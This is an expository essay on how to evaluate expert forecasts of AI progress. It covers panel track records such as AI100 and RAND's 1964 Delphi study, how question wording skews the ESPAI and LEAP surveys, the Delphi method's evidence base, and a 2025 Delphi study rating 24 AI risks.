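One advantage of a historical overview over a bare number is that it can expose past errors. The 2016 AI100 panel expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon. Five years later, the 2021 panel wrote that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had not materialised, and it attached a set of notes on the 2016 report. A reader who knows that the 2016 panel was too optimistic about cars, and that the 2021 panel was too cautious about language models, has a better idea of how wrong such groups can be in both directions.

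Histories also show what a panel counts as evidence. The 2021 panel warned that research tuned too closely to benchmarks could lead the field away from AI that serves people's needs. Readers could infer that high test scores would not persuade its members. The panel also named achievements that would have impressed it, such as independent mathematical discoveries, which it listed as an open challenge. By 2026, AI100's panel described mathematics as one of the fields AI was already transforming, though people had believed it was beyond AI's reach, according to Smith. The 2021 panel had made no forecast about mathematics, but outsiders could compare its list with later events.

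Outsiders can also check a panel's history today. The 2021 panel wrote that members of the US Congress mentioned AI more than ten times as often in the 2017–18 session as in earlier ones. Anyone with access to the congressional record can verify this by counting the mentions. If several such claims are wrong, readers have reason to distrust the panel's claims that are harder to check.

But a panel may also inherit a selective history. On the panel of historians and engineers that Handby introduced in *The Coming AI Tsunami*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos argued that the victors wrote the mainstream histories of AI. In the 1980s, many people didn't count work on neural networks as AI at all. A careful panel in 1990 might have left out the line of research that later mattered most, even if every fact in its report was correct.

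Some groups go beyond history and publish forecasts that can later be checked. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023. It also projected that training methods would become 3 to 20 times as efficient. Together, these imply an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times, a wide range that still rules out many outcomes. The forecast is hard to score because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and if the figure falls short, the forecasters can say that recent trends didn't continue.

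The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that developments had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress described in the previous edition. This judgment has some of Kurzweil's problem, because the panel was grading its own work in words. The annual State of AI Report also marks its own forecasts, but those in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) are specific enough for others to repeat the marking. One of the nine forecasts is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase.

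### Goldman's tests for a lay reader

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what laypeople can do when experts disagree about something laypeople can't judge for themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to assess the experts rate them, the experts' interests and biases, and the experts' track records.

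A layperson who can't follow an argument may still notice whether an expert answers objections or avoids them. A joint report gives readers little chance to see this, because the panel's members settle their disputes before publication. Readers can instead compare it with a report that reaches a different conclusion, such as *AI 2027* on scaling.

Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their number adds no weight to the guru's view. Extra experts add weight only if they might have reached a different view had the first expert been wrong. The AAAI and AI100 panels both doubted that scaling would be enough, but they were not independent. Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 AI100 panel, also sat on AAAI's. So did Horvitz, who founded AI100, Peter Stone, who chaired its first panel, and Hiroaki Kitano, a member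 of its second. The 475 survey respondents add some weight, though most presumably read the same papers.

Both panels do very well on credentials. As with LEAP's recruitment by citations, these are mainly evidence of good research.

People's interests suggest which errors to look for, though they don't show who is right. Many AAAI members work on planning, logic and other branches of AI that would gain funding and status if scaling proved insufficient. The heads of AI companies would gain from the opposite conclusion. AI100's purpose gives it a milder bias. According to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021), the study was partly meant to counter hype. People who set out to correct exaggeration may lean towards caution, and in 2021 that would have been a mistake.

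Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts, because people who can't judge a claim when it is made can sometimes check it later. Today only people who know astronomy can tell whether a prediction of an eclipse in 2040 is correct, but on the day anybody can look up. This check requires a dated prediction, so a panel that publishes none deprives its readers of the best test they have.

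Another problem with applying this test to AI100 is that most of the members changed between the last two panels, although the computer scientist Toby Walsh served on both. AI100's record is therefore largely that of other people. It can show whether this way of writing reports tends to produce good forecasts, but not whether the 12 members of 2026 are good forecasters.

By these tests, a panel's historical overview gives it the most authority on the present state of the field and the range of plausible explanations. Readers should give its forecasts extra weight only if the panel argues for its third premise, that the causes it has identified will continue to operate, or if its members have forecast well before.

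### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike an astronomer predicting an eclipse, a respected panel can affect what it predicts. Governments and companies read its report before deciding what to fund, and those decisions can affect how fast AI develops.

In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) treat promises about a technology as part of how people build it, since promises attract money, recruit researchers and coordinate firms that have never met. Once enough people accept a promise, they begin to treat it as a target. Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the period to two years. Chip companies came to plan around the trend, partly because each expected its competitors to keep up with it, and their efforts helped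 make the extrapolation accurate.

AI100's committee openly hopes for influence. In the preface to the 2021 report, it wrote that the first report had influenced discussions on government advisory boards, and that the second might help companies allocate resources and funders set priorities. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) describes its plan as building on and extending AI100's review of the field. A panel's account of AI's history thus became a starting point for proposals about future public research.

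Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic science. He looked back over some 25 years, found that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers once promised, and was especially doubtful about attempts to build general-purpose robots. Historians often blame the report for a wave of cuts that spread beyond Britain, although the historian Jon Agar, on the same panel as Galanos, stressed that the slump had many causes. Agar also found a 1971 letter in which the council's chairman gave Lighthill what Agar called "an incredible steer". Goldman's question about interests therefore applies to the people who commission a report as well as those who write it.

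Influence of this kind makes track records harder to interpret. Suppose a milestone is five years away at current spending, and a famous panel predicts that it will take more than six. Funders respond by cutting their budgets by a fifth. If progress is proportional to spending, the milestone now takes 6.25 years. The forecast comes true only because funders acted on it, and the panel's reputation grows. A warning can instead damage a panel's reputation if people act on it, prevent the harm, and then conclude that the panel was alarmist.

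How much a panel's authority matters depends on who funds the research. In 1973 a single report to a public funder could do a lot of damage. Today's largest models depend on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment, and AI100's doubts about scaling seem unlikely to redirect much of it. They could have more effect on university research and regulation. Forecasts that investors use are a greater concern. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting models based on trends in computing power increasingly shape investment in AI, and they want independent researchers to challenge these models' assumptions and compare their predictions with events.

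Caveats also tend to be lost before a forecast reaches the people who make decisions. The headline on Constantin's article about the 2026 AI100 report was that scaling "is running out of road". Constantin explains in the article that the panel expects a shift to other methods, but someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that progress is about to stop.

### One passage, sentence by sentence

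Readers can protect themselves by sorting a panel's sentences into history, inference and forecast. The 2021 AI100 panel's summary of the prospects for more general AI is a good passage to practise on, because it mixes all three in one paragraph. The table lists its main statements in order.

| Statement | Type | Could anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The field is still far from producing fully general AI systems." | Inference | No. "Far" could mean many years or many missing abilities. |
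| There has been important progress on three key capabilities. | History, with a judgement about what is important | Partly. The progress is on record, but its importance is open to dispute. |
| Transformers have become the standard approach to language, with uses in translation and web search. | History | Yes, and readers could check it in 2021. |
| Training one network on a variety of tasks is an influential approach. | History | Roughly, by counting later papers that used it. |
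| Rewarding a system for exploring new areas is "a promising direction". | Inference, with an implied forecast | Only with a date and a measure of success. |
| AI will "likely remain very far from human abilities" unless it is more tightly coupled to the physical world. | Forecast with a condition | Only after rewriting. |

The middle statements are the best supported. A minister or investor would be most likely to act on the first and last, which are the two a reader can't check. The first contains a forecast too, even though it looks like a description of the present. Nobody can know how far away general AI is without knowing how long the remaining work will take.

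Scoring the last statement would require a deadline, a probability in place of "likely", and a decision about which human abilities count. If the panel had meant an 80% chance by the end of 2026, the score would depend heavily on which abilities were chosen. If they include cooking dinner, the forecast is true almost by definition, since a system with no connection to the physical world can't cook, and the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the test is whether such a system can help prove a famous open conjecture in mathematics, the forecast fails, because in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of an AI model, as AIhub reported. The score is then (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as high. The 17 members who signed the statement may not have agreed on which abilities they meant.

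## Wording the questions

The AI100 panel's statement about human abilities could score very well or very badly because readers had to decide afterwards what it referred to. Organisers can avoid this by specifying what each question refers to before anyone answers, but their wording can still shift the experts' answers by decades.

### What a usable question needs

A usable question needs a clearly defined event, a deadline, a source that will settle it, and a baseline, which is the latest value of whatever the experts are forecasting. In spring 2026, for example, LEAP's organisers asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and METR's measurements would settle the question.

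That baseline was correct when the survey opened on 20 April but out of date before it closed on 11 May. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of December were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. AI had therefore passed the public's median forecast before the survey closed. Two people with the same view of AI could have given different answers because one replied in April and the other on 10 May. Organisers can print the date of the baseline and record when each person answers.

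Defining the event is usually harder. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most people work in. Suppose there are 100 professions and the 20 largest employ 60% of workers. A machine that could do only those 20 would meet the second definition but not the first.

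Respondents can also struggle with a question that seems clear to the people who wrote it. METR (2026), which surveyed people about their use of AI tools, considers difficulty with complex quantitative questions the most severe problem with surveys. It asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced, because someone who finishes twice as many tasks may spend the extra time on less important ones. Having test respondents think aloud as they answer can reveal misunderstandings early. Grace, in *FAQ*, describes doing this for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016.

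### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's organisers ask about some topics in several ways and assign the versions to respondents at random. The survey's respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal when it ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the exact definitions behind the two best-known results.

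One group of respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

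The two events are nearly the same. If machines can do every task, probably no occupation would be left, so full automation should come at about the same time or earlier, but the respondents expected it decades later.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
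| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Each date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.)

Because the organisers assigned the questions at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but mention two differences in how they asked. Only the people forecasting tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The later date could still be right, because the hardest job determines when all jobs are automated. The hardest task likewise determines the date for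 all tasks, but the survey didn't prompt the people forecasting tasks to think about it.

A newspaper could have reported either 2047 or 2116 as the date when AI researchers expected machines to overtake people, because each date was a fair summary of the answers to one question. Changes over time are a little more reliable because the organisers keep the wording almost identical. Between 2022 and 2023, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier. But between 2016 and 2022, one moved a year earlier and the other 28 years later, so even the direction of a change can depend on the question.

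Other changes in wording had little effect. ESPAI's organisers asked one group for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked a second group about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and a third about the outcome within 100 years. The median answers were all 5% or 10%. In the first group, 47% of people gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the second. The second group should have given lower probabilities, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster, but a difference of four points could be chance.

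In the XPT, by contrast, a change in format lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The organisers gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that researchers seem to have observed this effect only once, and doubts that respondents who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of 1%. The result still suggests that organisers should test the format before asking about very unlikely events.

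### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI's organisers also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and named the year by which the event had each chance of happening. The other half received dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability for each. Both formats describe the same curve, so someone who names 2040 as the year with a 50% chance should also answer 50% when asked about the chance by 2040.

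The two question formats produced answers that differed by a factor of two. People who named years gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2040, 17 years after 2023. The forecasts from people who gave probabilities did not reach 50% until 2057, 34 years after 2023. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. If the organisers had used only one format, they would have published 2040 or 2057, and readers would not have known that the other format could give such a different date.

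One likely reason is anchoring. A list that extends to 50 years makes 50 years seem like a sensible time to wait, so people may assign some probability to the later dates. Someone asked for the 10% year starts with an early date and may not move far enough from it for the other two answers. Neither format is neutral, so the best an organiser can do is use both and publish the difference in results.

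AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against summarising such a survey by a single median year. It pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and suggests saying that experts gave a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a better summary, though the range combines the experts' uncertainty about AI with the effect of the wording, and adding respondents would not reduce either.

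The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then the answers were 21 months old, and AI had already progressed faster in mathematics than the respondents had forecast, as Todd notes.

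### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

LEAP's question ran to three and a half pages because it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress in detail. It asked experts what share of LEAP's panelists would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' answer for "rapid" was 23%. That figure is not the probability of rapid progress, although the organisers confused the two.

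The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. But in the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented the 23% as the chance that the scenario would happen, and in a footnote they described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose it.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained it to the organisers and then to the public. The organisers changed the wording in several places. The main passage now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

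The same distinction applies in elections, where a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters for LEAP. Three experts have different expectations about AI and about their colleagues.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
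|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 60% | 20% | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 10% | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% |
| Chloe | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 0% = 24% |

All three should answer 24%, although Chloe thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Ana does. If the organisers had asked for the chance that a majority would choose "rapid", they would have answered 10%, 20% and 40%, because all three expect a majority to choose "rapid" only if progress is rapid.

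The best answer also depends on the scoring. Ben expects a share of 10% with probability 0.8 and a share of 80% with probability 0.2. titotal reports that LEAP scores answers by squared error, in which case Ben should give the mean, 24%. If LEAP used absolute error, he should give the median, 10%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave the share, so nobody can convert the 23% into a probability.

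Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Anyone who expected less progress still had to treat "slow" as the best match, so the answers can't show how many people found all three scenarios too optimistic. Starting with such an ambitious "slow" scenario may also have made the other two seem more likely.

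The organisers had a good reason for asking about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and nobody could then score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that some experts will say "rapid" whatever happens, and that asking them to predict their colleagues' answers separates their own view from the panel's. But as the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows, a single answer about colleagues can't reveal what someone believes about AI. titotal accepted Karger's point that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, but proposed also asking for the expert's own probability, even though nobody could score it, and keeping the questions about the panel for measuring accuracy. The extra question would have prevented the dispute, though it would take each respondent a few more minutes.

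### Letting the panel settle the question

In its spring 2026 survey, LEAP again used the panel's later opinion to settle a question, but this time it asked about a majority. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

For this question, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a professional who was better than 90% of their colleagues in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same article gives another definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the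 vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The second definition sets a higher standard of performance but has no cost limit and doesn't require AI to succeed in every occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the median year for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

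It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates apply only if the panel agrees at some point this century. The overall probability by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. By the same calculation it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

Asking "whether" separately from "when" is still an improvement on older surveys. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of naming a year, but left those answers out of their averages. Of their 170 respondents, 28 ticked "never" when asked for the year by which human-level machines would be 90% likely. The median answer of 2075 covers only those who named a year, and would have been later if "never" had been counted as later than any year.

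Letting the panel decide has advantages. No statistical office will announce that AGI exists, and nobody in 2026 can write a rule that covers every system people might build by 2050. Experts then will know what the systems can do and can judge doubtful cases.

The drawback is that the panel judges its own forecasts. If its members share a tendency to overrate AI, they may forecast that the panel will agree early that AGI has arrived, and then agree early, which would give them good scores for predicting each other. A member who forecast 2047 also has a motive to vote that AGI arrived that year, though one vote among hundreds rarely matters. The forecast date is also when most panelists recognise AGI, which could be years after it arrives. The question can be settled only if the panel still exists, and LEAP's organisers have planned surveys only until 2028.

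A separate jury would remove much of the circularity, especially if its members had made no forecasts and saw the same test results and economic data. When an outside body already measures something, such as electricity use, there is little reason to ask for opinions.

### Getting experts to state their uncertainty

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variance in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the organisers had asked only for best guesses, they would have missed the second half. The total variance is about twice the variance between experts, so the full spread, measured as a standard deviation, is about 1.4 (√2) times as wide as the best guesses suggest.

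The order of the questions also matters. An expert who first says 2040 will tend to anchor on that year and give a narrow range around it, perhaps 2036 to 2046. It is better to ask about the extremes first. The organiser can ask for a year so early that the expert sees only a 10% chance of the event by then, and what would have to happen for it to come that soon. The organiser then asks for a year so late that the expert sees only a 10% chance of the event still not having happened, and what could cause such a delay. The median comes last. As a simple check, the organiser can offer an imaginary bet on whether the true date will fall between the expert's 25th and 75th percentiles. The range is too wide if the expert would much rather bet on "inside", and too narrow if they prefer "outside".

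Organisers can also check an expert's consistency by asking questions in both of ESPAI's formats. If an expert names 2040 as the year with a 50% chance and later gives a 30% chance by 2040, the organisers can show them both answers and ask which one they believe. This takes more time than a mass survey usually allows, but a small panel can do it in an afternoon.

Written reasons help to explain the numbers. LEAP's respondents wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys. A written reason can show that someone expects fast progress because of one company's announcement, or that they have misread the question. LEAP's organisers excluded a question about students' use of AI from their analysis because too many people had misinterpreted it.

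Breaking a large question into parts can make the reasons for a forecast easier to check. To forecast the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, an expert could estimate what share of workers will use it and for what share of their hours. If 60% of workers use it for 30% of their hours, and they work about as long as everyone else, the forecast is 18%, which happens to match the median forecast of LEAP's experts. A colleague who disagrees can say whether the 60% or the 30% is wrong, and different surveys may have data on each.

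Combining ranges takes more care than combining single numbers. Suppose the expert's 10th percentiles are 40% of workers and 20% of hours. Multiplying them gives 8%, but this is not the 10th percentile of the answer. If the two errors are unrelated, there is only a 1% chance that both parts fall below their low values, and the chance of a result under 8% will usually be well below 10%. The expert would have to simulate many combinations of the two parts or estimate the range for the whole directly.

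The way an organiser splits a question can push the probability up or down. When Tetlock's experts considered many separate ways for events to unfold, they gave probabilities that added up to far more than 1. Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of necessary steps tends to give too low an answer, especially if the expert forgets that success at one step often makes the next more likely. Suppose AGI requires three breakthroughs and an expert gives each a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If the second is 80% likely given the first, and the third is 80% likely given the first two, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%. So the organiser should ask for the chance of each step given the ones before it, and also for a direct estimate of the whole. If the direct estimate differs from the product of the steps, the expert has to find out why before giving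 a final answer.

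## Discussion and revision between rounds

A panel gains little from what one member knows unless that member can tell the others. Discussing the questions in a room lets experts share what they know, but it also creates pressure to agree. Several procedures let experts learn from each other and then answer again, and the best known is the Delphi method.

### The Delphi method, round by round

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe a classical version that begins without fixed questions. Members say which developments they think matter, and the organiser turns their replies into a questionnaire. Most later studies skip this step and start with a questionnaire the organisers wrote. Each member fills it in privately.

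The organiser then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Suppose the median date for a milestone is 2040 and the quartiles are 2034 and 2052. A member who said 2060 learns that at least three-quarters of the panel expect it sooner, and the organiser asks for an explanation. Perhaps this member thinks the necessary computers will need power stations that nobody has begun to build. The organiser sends that reason to the whole panel with the next questionnaire, without naming the member. Everyone answers again and can keep or change their date.

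The rounds end when the answers stop changing much, even if they still differ. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough, partly because people drop out after each one. They also warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. The panel's forecast is the median or mean of the last round's answers.

Anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to the most famous or most stubborn member and lets them change their minds without losing face. But it can't supply facts that a panelist is missing, so the method also needs feedback. Feedback carries a risk, because a median shows dissenters how far they are from the majority without giving any reason to think the majority is right.

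Rowe and Wright tested this in an earlier experiment. Some participants saw the group's average before answering again, some saw other people's reasons but no average, and some saw neither. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes that didn't tend to help. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending the average together with reasons from every member, including those near the middle, since two people can give the same date for different reasons.

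### Procedures that let the experts talk

Written feedback is slow, and members can't easily ask a colleague what a comment meant. Three other procedures include a meeting. The table is based on a comparison by Baret and colleagues.

| Procedure | How experts exchange views | How they reach the final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing, through the organiser | Private answers, averaged with equal weights |
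| Nominal group technique | Face to face with a facilitator, after private estimates | Private answers, averaged with equal weights |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Usually online with a facilitator, after private estimates, mainly to make sure everyone understands the question | Private answers, with more weight for experts who did well on test questions |
| Sheffield method | Usually face to face, with a facilitator who makes sure everyone contributes equally | One answer that the group agrees on |

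The Sheffield method relies most on the facilitator, because its members don't give a private answer at the end. A facilitator who ends the discussion too early, or lets their own opinion show, can change the result. The advantage is that the group has to work through its differences instead of averaging its members' answers.

It isn't clear that panelists make more accurate estimates by talking than by writing. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique. The nominal group technique did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in the other three. They prefer Delphi because it is cheaper and nobody has to find a date when everyone is free.

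### What RAND's experts expected of intelligent machines

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND introduced the Delphi method to the public in a 1963 article in *Management Science*. They had to wait to publish because the experiment it described, from the early 1950s, was about how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount.

A year later, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) applied it to science and technology up to 50 years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 members replied.

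The automation panel's final list ranked 25 developments by median date. A machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150 came 18th, ahead of automated highways and newspapers printed at home. The organisers had first asked, roughly, when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They then asked about the IQ test instead, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could answer printed questions, and the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

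CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in April 2026 on a public leaderboard that gives AI models a test from Mensa Norway. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had scored 136 the year before. The panel's forecast was for a score above 150, and this is only one of many IQ tests, so 2026 is an approximate date. By that date, the wait was about 62 years, compared with the 26 the panel expected. No reasonable choice of test would move the date back to 2000.

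The panel's answers moved closer together while the forecast got worse. The upper quartile was 2025 in the third questionnaire, which was almost exactly right, but 2000 in the fourth. Some of that change was reasonable, since the new wording described an easier task. Even so, the members ended up agreeing unusually closely, with a gap of 16 years between the quartiles. Across the study, that gap was on average about as wide as the distance to the event, which in this case would have been 26 years.

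According to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), many of the study's other forecasts did come true, including artificial organs that keep people alive.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that panel membership changed between rounds, that many questions were ambiguous, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. The two-month gaps also made it difficult to know why people changed their minds. The war panel's estimates of the chance of a major war fell between June 1963 and January 1964, and nobody who answered both times raised their estimate for the next ten years. Gordon and Helmer thought events in those seven months might be responsible. The same problem affects any Delphi study of AI today, because an important new model can easily come out between two rounds.

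### Why agreement is not accuracy

When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. The gap would shrink by the same amount if the panel learned nothing and every member moved three-eighths of the way towards the median, which would not change.

Whether revision makes a panel more accurate depends on which experts change their forecasts. Suppose four experts predict that a milestone will arrive in 2038, 2042, 2060 and 2060, and it arrives in 2040. Their mean forecast is 2050, ten years late. The table shows what happens if some of them move halfway towards that mean in the second round.

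| Who moves | Second-round answers | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2044, 2046, 2055, 2055 | 2050 |
| Only the two who said 2060 | 2038, 2042, 2055, 2055 | 2047.5 |
| Only the two who were nearly right | 2044, 2046, 2060, 2060 | 2052.5 |

The answers become more alike in all three cases, but the mean improves only when the less accurate members change their answers more than the others do. Sharing reasons can make this happen, because members who read a better argument than their own have grounds to revise, whereas seeing only the group's average doesn't tell them whether they should.

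An experiment that Rowe and Wright describe fits this explanation. Staff of a computing company and naval personnel answered factual questions over several rounds. Each group became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on the rest, perhaps because people who know little about a subject can't recognise a good answer. A computer scientist on a mixed panel may have the same difficulty with questions about wages.

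### What the experiments found

The main evidence on accuracy comes from a review of experiments that Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, published in 1999. They counted how often each method won:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain average of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary meeting | 5 | 1 | 2 |

(Their 2001 chapter gives one tie in the second row.)

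If the methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons against plain averages less than 1% of the time. It would win at least five of six against ordinary meetings about 11% of the time, so the evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is weaker than it looks. A count of wins also doesn't show how much more accurate Delphi was. Rowe and Wright judged it substantially more accurate than ordinary meetings but only somewhat more accurate than plain averages. They found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

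These experiments were also very different from forecasting AI. Many used students, and the typical question had an answer in a reference book, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Dalkey and Brown, who worked on RAND's own experiments, noted that only a few had dealt with forecasts, and those were usually short-range. The laboratory versions also often left out the exchange of reasons, which may have made Delphi look less useful than it is. On the other hand, real experts can be stubborn in ways that students answering factual questions are not.

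The number of rounds seems to matter less than the quality of the feedback. In one experiment, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. In another, it rose until the fourth and then stayed level. Two experiments with panels of three to 11 people found no clear effect of panel size. Rowe and Wright suggest using five to 20 experts from different specialisms, but admit that future research could overturn their advice.

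A Delphi study should therefore do modestly better than a one-off survey, as long as its members exchange reasons. Nobody has shown that this advantage extends to forecasts twenty years ahead.

### A panel of 272 experts on 24 risks

Some recent studies of AI use much larger panels than Rowe and Wright recommend. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers at financial companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

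The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, loss of privacy and AI-assisted weapons. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Before the second and third rounds, they received charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

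On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no additional measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical and cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12%. Four other risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

"Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to society on a similar scale. A loss of $100 billion is far easier to imagine than a million deaths, and the ratings don't show which an expert had in mind. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after finding that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because one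 event could count under several headings. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing any such conclusion.

Letting people rate only the risks they know may also skew the ratings, since those who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth in that vote but 20th in the severity ratings. Specialists may judge the risk better than the rest of the panel, or the two questions may have measured different things. The researchers acknowledge that they chose people for their knowledge of AI risks, not for their record as forecasters.

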